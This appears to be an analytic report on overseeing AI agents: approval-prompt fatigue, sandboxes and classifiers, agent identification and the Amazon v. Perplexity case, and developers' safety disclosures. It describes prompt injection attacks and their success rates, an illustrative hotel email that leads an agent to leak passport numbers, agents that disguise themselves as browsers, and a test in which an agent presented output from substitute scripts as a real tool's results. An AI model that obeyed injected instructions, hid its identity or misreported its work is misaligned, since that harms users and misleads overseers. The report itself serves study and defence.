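Repeated approval requests seem to make people less careful. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that difference may come from differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Tired users may turn prompts off without trusting the agent more, which complicates Anthropic's earlier interpretation of rising automatic approval as growing trust.

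Fatigue doesn't explain every bad approval, though. In Yan's second group, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically, so participants saw ten prompts instead of 18. They approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, no better than the group that saw every prompt. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter much, but the result suggests people sometimes approve a request because it sounds helpful.

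In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. This is some evidence that people pay more attention to a plan than to its individual steps. However, the high approval rate could mean that most commands are safe, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Prompts can also lead people to approve everything automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and users' files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31; some involved both. The study doesn't show how often automatic approval causes problems, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

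### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

If people often approve bad requests, limiting what an agent can do may be safer. The travel agency could give its agent access to itineraries but not to passport numbers. The agent could still confuse two customers called Anna Berg, and a tired employee could approve the email, but the email could not contain a passport number.

A sandbox lets an agent act freely inside it but stops the agent from reaching anything outside without permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. It adds that this is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

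Auto mode is less strict than a sandbox, which blocks everything outside its boundary. Its classifier judges each action and can get it wrong. In Anthropic's controlled test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so adding a human check would have raised the total to 943. About one command in ten would still have got through.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical. Anthropic was also testing its own product shortly before making it the default. This evidence that auto mode reduces harm in practice is weaker than the controlled test's evidence that people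 miss dangerous commands.

Other evidence favours automatic limits. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where the data in each file came from and can block an action that breaks the user's original instructions. It reduced the rate at which one agent carried out unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

Letting users write the limits worked less well. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and users chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Overall, the share of unrequested actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action individually. Yan recruited some of the group separately, so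 the comparison is not fully randomised. It still suggests that strict defaults from a developer or deployer may protect people better than rules they write themselves.

Sandboxes and narrow permissions can't fully replace approval, because some jobs require actions in the outside world. The travel agency's agent has to email customers, and the accounting agent has to send the auditor something. Shi and DiFranzo recommend asking for approval just before an action that is hard to reverse, instead of at every click, and showing exactly what will change. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the prompt should also show whether the action can be undone. Anthropic made auto mode the default but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

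## How do agents identify themselves to people and websites?

Anna Berg never chose the travel agency's agent. The agency controlled the approval prompts, logs and stop buttons, so she could not use any of them when the agent emailed her another customer's passport number. It would have helped her more if the email had stated that an AI agent wrote it for the agency and had given an employee's address. She might then have suspected that the agent was mixing up other customers too, and she would have known where to report it.

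Website owners and sellers also need to know when they are dealing with an agent and who it is acting for. An airline may want a person to confirm the order before it sells a non-refundable ticket, but it can only ask for this if it can tell that the buyer is an agent. If it doesn't know who the agent is acting for, it can accept or block the order, but it can't check with the customer or report a fault to the developer.

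### Disclosure to people

Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 products in the 2025 Index disclose by default that they are AI. They summarise this as most agents not disclosing that they are AI, but an agent could introduce itself as an AI in every email even if its documentation never mentions this.

The figure also combines people who start an agent with people the agent contacts. Someone who types a request into ChatGPT already knows that it is an AI, but the people who receive the resulting emails may not, and they benefit most from legal disclosure duties such as the EU AI Act's. A field that covered only people who did not start the agent would be more useful.

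Enterprise platforms have some reason to leave disclosure to their customers, because the travel agency controls its emails and could easily add a disclosure to each one. But Staufer and colleagues point out that these businesses may not know that anyone expects disclosure, or may have no incentive to provide it. The agency might well think its customers prefer a reply that seems to come from a person.

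Only three of the 30 products support watermarking of the media they generate. Staufer and colleagues give two examples: SynthID, which hides a detectable pattern in the content, and C2PA, a standard for attaching a record of a file's origin. These can help someone judge whether a photograph is real, but they would not tell Berg which business sent her an email. They also don't help identify an agent that clicks "buy", because the click doesn't generate any media to mark.

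### What a website can see

A request for a web page normally includes a User-Agent string, a short label for the software that sent it, such as a version of Chrome. The request also comes from an IP address, which identifies an internet connection. A website's operator can compare both with lists that developers publish, and can use a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages.

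| Signal | What it tells the website | What it fails to prove |
|---|---|---|
| User-Agent string | What the software calls itself | That the label is true |
| Published IP range | That the request came from a network the developer lists | Which user gave the instruction, or what the agent may do |
| robots.txt | Nothing about the visitor; it tells visitors which pages to avoid | That the visitor read it or will comply |

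A User-Agent string is weak evidence of which program sent a request because any program can send any string. For example, a scraper can send ClaudeBot's string, and an agent can send Chrome's. IP addresses are harder to fake because the website replies to the address in the request, and an impostor who doesn't control that address won't receive the reply. But a company may run several products on the same network, so the address may not show which product sent the request.

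Seven of the 30 products publish both a stable User-Agent string and IP ranges that a website can check. Six use strings like Chrome's and connect from residential or local addresses, so they resemble ordinary browser traffic. The other 17 fit neither description.

Staufer and colleagues describe the six as mimicking human traffic, but some of them may do so unintentionally. Perplexity's Comet is a browser on the user's own computer, so it necessarily uses that person's connection. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, runs on a computer that OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI can publish the addresses it uses. Comet is also built on the same open-source code as Chrome, so it would send a Chrome-like string unless Perplexity changed it. Browser Use more clearly intends the resemblance, because its developer advertises that the agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

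Promises about robots.txt are also hard to interpret. For six products, the developer states that its crawlers respect the file. A crawler collects pages for the company's own purposes, such as a search index, whereas an agent visits a page because a user gave it a task. Staufer and colleagues found that such agents often ignore robots.txt, so a promise about a company's crawler may not cover its agent. Sixteen products have no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how they access the web. Many of these are enterprise platforms that get web pages through another company's scraper or search service.

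Some agents can bypass web pages. Twenty of the 30 products support MCP, and six, all enterprise platforms, support Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents from different companies can exchange tasks. A shop can set up an MCP server for agents, separate from its website, and require them to log in. But supporting these protocols doesn't mean an agent always identifies itself, because an agent that supports MCP can still visit a shop through an ordinary browser, and most small shops probably offer only a website.

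### Signed requests

ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that signed its requests. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a standard published as RFC 9421 (HTTP is the protocol browsers and websites use to communicate). The method uses two long, mathematically related numbers called keys. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one.

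Suppose the agent is about to pay for the cheesecake supplies:

1. OpenAI has already created the two keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website. RFC 9421 does not fix where developers should publish keys, so a related proposal, Web Bot Auth, specifies a standard location.
2. The agent's software selects the parts of the request that the signature will cover, such as the shop's domain and the address of the checkout page. It adds the time, an expiry time and the name of the key, and arranges everything in a fixed format. It then computes a signature from this text with the private key and sends the signature with the request, along with a list of what it covers.
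3. The shop fetches the public key and rebuilds the same text from the request it received. If the text is *m* and the signature is *s*, the shop checks whether Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) is true. The check fails if anyone has altered a covered part of the request.

A signature is much better evidence of identity than a User-Agent string. An impostor can copy the string but can't sign a new request without the private key. A copied signature is of limited use because it expires and, if it covers the shop's domain, won't work at another shop.

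A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds OpenAI's private key, but not that the user authorised the purchase. If the agent misunderstands the request for cheesecake supplies and buys the ticket to Japan, its signature on that order will still be valid. A signature also isn't evidence of good conduct, since a signed agent can ignore robots.txt or send far too many requests.

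Staufer and colleagues argue that without signing, it is harder to verify an agent's identity or prove what it did. Their argument is stronger for identity than for actions, because a signature protects only the parts of the request it covers. It may not prove what was in the basket unless the software includes a digest (a short code computed from the order's contents). Even then, the shop would need OpenAI's records to find out what the user had asked for.

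Some agents outside the Index also sign their requests. In August 2025, Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and delivers their pages, announced the first "signed agents" it recognised: ChatGPT Agent, Block's Goose, and the agents that run on two browser services, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Two months later, Visa announced a protocol that uses the same kind of signature to help merchants recognise shopping agents. Several companies had therefore built the technology, but these announcements don't show how much agent traffic is signed.

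Signing is easier for agents that run on a developer's servers, because the private key can stay there. A browser such as Comet would have to either store a key on each user's computer, where someone could copy it, or get a signature from Perplexity's servers for each request.

### Does the agent count as its user?

Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user, and that robots.txt should therefore not restrict them. On this view, a person who may look up the price of cream cheese may also send an assistant to do it.

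This is a good argument for letting an agent read a public page its user could read, but a less convincing reason for the agent not to identify itself. A human assistant who pays with somebody else's card may have to explain whose it is, and an agent could visit hundreds of shops in a minute, which one person can't do.

Perplexity publishes User-Agent strings for two of its programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that the company also used undeclared crawlers with generic labels to get around blocks. To test this, Cloudflare created new, unpublicised websites and barred all bots in robots.txt. When its staff asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers included details of their contents. The company responded that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase for Perplexity's.

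Cloudflare's test is decent evidence that Perplexity's service obtained pages despite robots.txt. It doesn't settle whether assistants should obey robots.txt when they fetch pages for a user, because Cloudflare's staff had asked for the information, as any user might. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells tools for blocking bots.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon likens shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity's Comet resembles a delivery app in that one company supplies it to all its users and could negotiate with shops on their behalf, but it also follows each user's instructions, as an assistant would.

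### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's agent, the Assistant. This illustrates the main weakness of voluntary identification, which is that a developer has a good reason not to identify its agent if it expects a website to block it.

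Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon alleged Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome while its agent used private customer accounts. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information. It must also show at least $5,000 of losses within a year. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists these elements and explains that the appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

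Comet's Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site, according to the appeals court's opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Perplexity therefore directs the visit step by step, but the user's computer contacts Amazon. Perplexity argued that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

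#### The injunction and the appeal

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", according to Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon*. On this view, a customer can't give an agent permission that Amazon has refused. The appeals court suspended the injunction for the duration of the appeal.

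Several organisations supported Perplexity. The caption of *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group; Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser; and EleutherAI, an AI research group.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the injunction. McCarthy (2026) quotes the main steps of the opinion in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't access anything in the legal sense. They concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity.

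The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The judges decided only what "access" means under the anti-hacking laws, on the evidence before them, and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling therefore does not give agents a right to enter every website, or to enter one without identifying themselves.

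Treating the user as the one who accesses Amazon may also leave users more exposed, because they may then be the ones who break Amazon's terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's users. He also recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG, which, as he understands the facts, supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. Ticketmaster won against RMG itself. Goldman suggests that a company that does enough to help its users may become the responsible party, but courts have not defined how much help is enough.

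#### After the appeal

*Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, and Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin, the new complaint accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted, and relied more on contract law.

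Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended case. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge later dismissed parts of the complaint but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, published on 1 December). That ruling didn't decide whether Amazon had proved those claims, so the legal position of agents like Comet remains unsettled.

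### Muse and the limits of robots.txt

Amazon had a similar dispute with Meta in September 2026. Meta launched Muse, an agent that can shop for its users, on 8 September, and Amazon blocked it on 20 September. Amazon objected, among other things, that Meta had not announced that Muse would use the store, that the agent did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can't see passwords. Signing Muse's requests would address the objection about identity but not the one about login details.

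Meta's documentation lists five crawlers but not Muse, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Meta also stated that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Amazon therefore had no name for Muse to put in its robots.txt file. On 22 September, that file had 101 blocks of rules, 100 of which barred crawlers or agents, including two Google agents, from the whole site.

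Amazon's robots.txt file has general rules for any visitor it does not name, and these put the cart, sign-in and account pages off limits to crawlers. A shopping agent needs those pages, so Search Engine Journal's conclusion that Amazon could not use the file to refuse Muse is slightly too strong. However, Meta presents Muse's visits as the user's own, and robots.txt can't force a visitor to comply.

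Amazon blocked Muse even though Muse does not identify itself, so websites can sometimes detect such agents. Muse runs on a virtual machine with its own browser, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. Its requests may therefore come from a data centre, which could make them easier to recognise than Comet's. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning concerned a browser on the user's own computer, and a court might see an agent on a company's machine differently.

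Amazon's position reflects a financial interest as well as a concern for openness. It earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and agents don't look at advertisements. However, its own Buy for Me agent, which makes purchases on other brands' sites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to The Paypers. Other sellers may welcome agents more readily. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, confirmed that Muse would be able to complete purchases through its platform.

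### Proposed remedies

Amazon's terms of service require agents to include text that identifies them in their requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. The requirement gives Amazon a contractual argument against customers who use an unidentified agent. However, a program can leave the text out or copy another agent's, as it can with any User-Agent string.

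In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. People dealing with that instance could then look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. They considered identifiers most useful where a system makes financial transactions or contacts real people, which covers the plane ticket and the email to Anna Berg. An identifier in that email could have led her to the agency, where an employee could have used it to find the log of that run.

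An identifier for each session is far more specific than a User-Agent string, which is usually the same for every user of a product, but it also creates a privacy risk. If a shopper's agent used one identifier at several shops, the shops could combine their records of what that person bought. A new identifier for each shop would reduce this risk, but the developer would still need to be able to trace it when something went wrong.

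*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro et al., 2026) proposes a file, similar to robots.txt, in which a website's owner states what agents may do on the site. A shop could let agents search its products but not place orders, or direct them to an interface built for software. This would give owners finer control than blocking a named agent from every page. It would also help developers who want their agents to follow a site's rules, because robots.txt was designed for crawlers that read pages and has no rule for agents that fill in forms.

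But the manifest is no easier to enforce than robots.txt. A website would still need signatures or some other check to tell which agents follow its rules, and it would have to offer those agents something in return. Amazon's robots.txt gives developers little reason to expect a benefit, since it bars nearly all the agents it names from the whole site.

Evidence of adoption is strongest for signing, which one of the 30 indexed products had working by the end of 2025. Shopify's decision to admit Muse suggests that some agents may gain access through agreements between companies before any common standard is widely adopted. That could work well for Meta and large sales platforms, but a small shop with its own website has no such agreement and would still have to work out who is visiting.

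## What do developers disclose about safety?

A shop that can identify an agent still doesn't know how often the agent buys the wrong thing. The developer may have tested this, and eight of the Index's 45 fields record what it has published about such tests and its other precautions. Across 30 products, these fields have 240 entries, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them (56%).

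| Safety field | Finding (of 30 products) |
|---|---|
| Guardrails | 9 have none documented |
| Sandboxing | 9 document it |
| Types of risk evaluated | 7 have system cards that cover catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse |
| Internal safety evaluations | 25 disclose no results |
| Third-party testing | 23 have no information; 3 have documented testing |
| Benchmark performance | 9 report capability benchmarks |
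| Bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure | 18 have a programme |
| Known incidents | 8 have incidents or reported concerns |

The total of 135 is a rough measure, since one of the eight fields concerns capability and an empty incident field may mean there were no incidents. The counts for each field are more informative. Eighteen products have a bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who report flaws) or another way to report flaws, but a company can offer this without publishing anything about the flaws people find. Most products have some documented guardrail, though describing one doesn't show how well it works. The developers of only five products disclose results from their own safety tests.

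Guardrails differ by type of product. Eight consumer agents limit what their tools can do, and seven have defences against prompt injection. Platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce mostly offer optional guardrails that the customer has to add. The developers of seven of the 13 enterprise products describe such options but no sandboxing.

Enterprise agents have the highest share of missing entries (69 of 104, or 66%), followed by browser agents (24 of 40, or 60%) and chat agents (42 of 96, or 44%). Earlier figures, which the University of Cambridge reported in February 2026, had the top two in reverse order, with browser agents at 64% and enterprise agents at 63%. The difference between those two types is therefore too small to mean much.

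Developers disclose more about the safety of chat agents on average, partly because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make many of them. Among chat agents, Claude Code has information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi each have it in only one. An agent's developer would therefore tell a buyer more about its safety disclosure than its type would.

The figures for third-party testing do not account for four products. The count of three products with documented testing also seems too low. Staufer and colleagues name Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, but the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page lists outside tests by SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks.

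### Safety and capability

The AI Agent Index site describes a significant gap between what developers disclose about capability and about safety. Developers have published agent-specific safety evaluations, which test the whole agent with its tools and permissions, for four of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They report capability benchmarks for nine of all 30 products in the index.

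The safety and capability figures need to be compared across the same 30 products. Only four products in the Index have an agent-specific system card, so the figures are four of 30 for safety (13%) and nine of 30 for capability (30%). The gap doesn't appear if the safety figure is left as four of 13 (31%).

The difference is real, but it amounts to five products, and 21 of the 30 don't report capability benchmarks either. If any internal safety result counts, the gap is four products, since nine have capability benchmarks and five have a safety result. At least four of those nine therefore lack internal safety results.

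Developers clearly say more about what their agents do than about how safely they do it. Every developer advertises what its agent can do, and most explain which tools it can use. There is less evidence that developers say much more about how well their agents perform than about how safe they are. HubSpot's page for Breeze, for example, describes 14 agents but gives no test results.

Four of the 13 most autonomous agents have an agent-specific card, while none of the other 17 products does. Citing only the 4-of-13 figure leaves out this difference and makes the most autonomous agents look worse than the rest. Their developers may feel more pressure to publish tests, or the largest AI companies may simply make more of these agents.

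### Four system cards, or fewer

The count of four products with agent-specific cards is fairly generous. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, Staufer and colleagues name only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper they add Codex and Claude Code, but Claude Code is a doubtful addition because its entries rely on the card for the Opus 4.5 model.

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a Google model for operating web pages, but none of the 30 entries has that name. Google's entries are Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise, and the paper doesn't specify which of them the card covers. ChatGPT Agent is the clearest of the four cases.

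Other entries also do not clearly separate the agent from the model. The guardrails and evaluated risks listed for ChatGPT in the AI Agent Index come from documentation for the GPT-5 model. Some of the 105 safety entries that have information might be blank under a stricter reading of the Index's rule on tests of models alone.

### Why a model's results don't carry over

Suppose the travel agency from earlier sections asks its agent to summarise an email from a hotel. The email contains a prompt injection, a hidden instruction to send the hotel the passport numbers of the agency's other customers, and the model follows it.

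In a chatbot without tools or customer records, the model can't send anything, and the worst result is a strange summary. If it has access to customer records and email, the same mistake leaks the passport numbers. If it also has memory, it may store the instruction and follow it again next week while working on a different email. An approval step might stop the leak, but the agency didn't include one.

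The model makes the same mistake in every version of this example. A test of how often the model follows hidden instructions would help the agency, but it wouldn't show what the agent could access after following them or whether anyone would notice. Both depend on the tools and permissions the agency chose, which the model's developer doesn't know.

An agent also faces attacks that a simple chatbot may never encounter. On 3 August 2026, OpenAI updated its safety results for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, which arrive in emails, web pages, files or tool responses, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average.

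If attacks are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 20 attacks, that is about 1% at the direct rate and 54% at the indirect rate. Real attacks are not independent, the two test sets used different attacks, and neither rate is the probability of a breach in an actual product. But someone who saw only the direct rate would badly underestimate how exposed an agent is when it reads other people's content.

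In an interview reported by Free Malaysia Today, Leon Staufer, the Index's lead author, said that evaluations should fit the context in which people use an agent, but that this is "very hard to do" and only the very big AI companies currently attempt it. HubSpot can't test every workflow its customers might build, but it could test a few typical ones with the default settings, such as an agent that answers customers' emails, and publish how often they went wrong.

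### What ChatGPT Agent's card tests

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) appeared on 17 July 2025, the day the product launched. It begins with tests for banned content, false statements and social bias, which any chat model might undergo. It then covers three risks specific to the product: hijacking through prompt injection, mistakes by the agent, and harmful requests from its user. The last part covers severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

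Some results compare the agent with Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, running on the o3 model. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | ChatGPT Agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored malicious or irrelevant instructions in a text browser | 99.5% | Not given |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions in a visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Resisted attempts to steal data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
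| Resisted attempts to make it fetch data and then leak it | 67% | 75% |
| Asked for confirmation before a relevant action | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 98% |

The newer agent did worse than the older one in four of the five comparisons, which is useful for a buyer to know and unlikely to appear in an advertisement. The 99.5% figure alone would be misleading. The weakest result, 67%, came from attacks that required the agent to take several steps, which a chatbot without tools couldn't do. OpenAI built the test sets differently, so the tool alone may not explain the difference between the first two rows.

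According to the card, the prompt injection figures cover only the model. In the product, an attack would also have to get past automated monitors and, for some actions, a request for confirmation. The complete product is therefore probably harder to hijack than the 67% suggests, but the card's section on prompt injection gives no success rate for it.

OpenAI reports that in the tests of mistakes, the agent asked for confirmation before completing a financial transaction in 100% of cases, so in the cheesecake example it should have asked before buying the plane ticket. The results table doesn't give the number of cases.

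OpenAI staff gave the agent eight tasks in which it might easily have shared sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. With so few tasks, the result rules out only very frequent failures, because an agent that failed 31% of such tasks would still pass eight in a row about 5% of the time.

The card also explains some design decisions that would not belong in a model card. OpenAI disabled the agent's memory at launch because an attacker might otherwise extract what the agent remembered about its user. It restricted the terminal's internet access for a similar reason. When the agent uses the visual browser on a sensitive site, such as a bank's, it pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

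SecureBio's testing is the best evidence in the card that tools change what a system can do. Its testers gave the agent ten hard biology questions that mainly required searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The agent performed at about o3's level on tasks that benefited little from gathering several sources. When the agent couldn't install a biological design tool in another task, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's results.

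The product also seems to have changed while SecureBio was testing it. The agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores on some questions fell below o3's. A developer can change the scaffolding without releasing a new model, so a system card may go out of date even if the product's name stays the same.

Government researchers also tested ChatGPT Agent, although its Index entry lists only SecureBio. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested prototypes from May until the July release, and that the company strengthened its safeguards after each round. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, also took part. The testing exposed a flaw that combined an ordinary software weakness with a weakness in the AI, so testing the model alone would probably have missed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business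 day.

### Comet's unpublished audit

The AI Agent Index's entry for Perplexity's browser, *Comet*, is much thinner. It lists "None found" for sandboxing, internal results, third-party testing and benchmarks. The other four safety fields contain information, which makes Comet slightly better documented than the average browser agent. But one of those four is the incident field, which includes a prompt injection flaw that Brave, a rival browser company, discovered and published.

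On 20 February 2026, seven weeks after the Index's cutoff date, the security firm Trail of Bits revealed that Comet had in fact undergone outside testing. Perplexity hired the firm before launching the browser in July 2025, according to *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). The auditors showed that prompt injections could extract private information from a user's Gmail account through Comet's assistant.

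The entry for third-party testing was correct, because the annotators recorded only public information and found none about such testing. Perplexity had been more careful than its disclosures suggested, since it had commissioned an outside audit. But people who connected their email to Comet in 2025 had no access to that audit when they made the decision.

Staufer and colleagues found documented prompt injection vulnerabilities for two of the five browser agents, Comet and Opera Neon. The other three, which include ChatGPT Atlas, may still be vulnerable. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) warns that Atlas becomes a more valuable target as it does more for its users. The company was using an automated attacker to look for flaws before anyone else exploited them. A popular agent will also attract more outside researchers, so it may have more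 published flaws for that reason alone.

### Reasons for withholding results

Security is the most defensible reason for withholding safety information. OpenAI leaves the details of successful attacks out of ChatGPT Agent's card to avoid giving future attackers a "roadmap". That is sensible, especially while a flaw is unfixed, but it doesn't justify withholding attack success rates, which the same card includes. Developers can also publish more once they have fixed a flaw, as the report on Comet illustrates.

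Developers may also want to protect trade secrets. A detailed test report could reveal how an agent's scaffolding filters web pages or decides when to ask the user, which a competitor could copy. That is some reason to withhold a full report, but a competitor would learn very little from knowing that an agent resisted 67% of attacks. The concern is also weaker for the seven products in the Index whose developers publish their framework's code.

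Some companies restrict who can read their documents, as Glean does with several policies and OpenAI does with its SOC 2 report. Large buyers can still learn a good deal from these documents, and a company may answer their questions more frankly if the answers stay private. But private disclosure doesn't help people such as Anna Berg, who never bought the agent that emailed her, and it prevents researchers from comparing reports. A public summary of what the testers examined and how often the agent failed would give both groups most of what they need without exposing the full report.

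Developers also have a self-interested reason to withhold safety results, because journalists and competitors can quote a published figure such as a 67% success rate. A product with published results may look worse than one without them, even if it is safer. Few companies will want to publish first unless customers or regulators demand the same figures from everyone.

Staufer and colleagues suggest that the pattern is a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies have high-level safety and ethics frameworks but selectively disclose the evidence outsiders need to assess the risks. Staufer also told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the language model and saying little about the agent built on it.

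The Index's counts partly support this charge. Fifteen products have a safety framework but only five have published internal safety results, so at least ten have a framework and no published internal results. A customer could easily read such a framework and assume the company had tested the agent.

But the counts don't show that developers are hiding anything. Disclosure is selective only if a developer has results and chooses not to publish some of them, and some of the ten may never have run the tests. Failing to test might be worse for safety, but it isn't selective disclosure. Most frameworks also apply to a whole company and don't commit it to publishing results for each product. The charge is strongest against a developer that advertises its agent as safe but can't point to any test of it.

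Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that companies could similarly misuse the Index by citing a favourable entry to make inadequate precautions look legitimate. Claude Code's entry is the most obvious example of one that could be misused this way, because its eight filled fields contain no test results.

### Disclosures later in 2026

OpenAI made the most visible changes after the cutoff date, though they mostly concern its models. On 25 March 2026, it opened a bug bounty for safety problems alongside its existing security bounty. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack ChatGPT Agent, its browser or similar products if the attack works at least 50% of the time.

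The programme's success-rate threshold is high for an attack that someone could send to thousands of people. An attack that worked one time in five would not qualify, although it could still do a lot of damage. OpenAI has described a 2025 attack that would only just have met the threshold. Outside researchers hid instructions in an email, and in testing these worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's messages.

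In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that combines ChatGPT with Codex and can work for hours at a time. Carey (2026) reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Work Promises Enterprise Automation* that it connects to Microsoft 365, Google Drive, Slack and Notion, and comes with automated security tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, covers the models, a family of three called Sol, Terra and Luna.

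The August update to that card added results relevant to agents, because the indirect attacks it covers arrive through tools. According to TechRepublic, these attacks succeeded slightly less often against the two smaller models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), than against the flagship. Customers therefore can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to hijack.

Anthropic published its own test of auto mode on 14 August. The test concerns Claude Code's permission system, which the Opus 4.5 card could not have covered, and it is better evidence about Claude Code than anything in the agent's Index entry.

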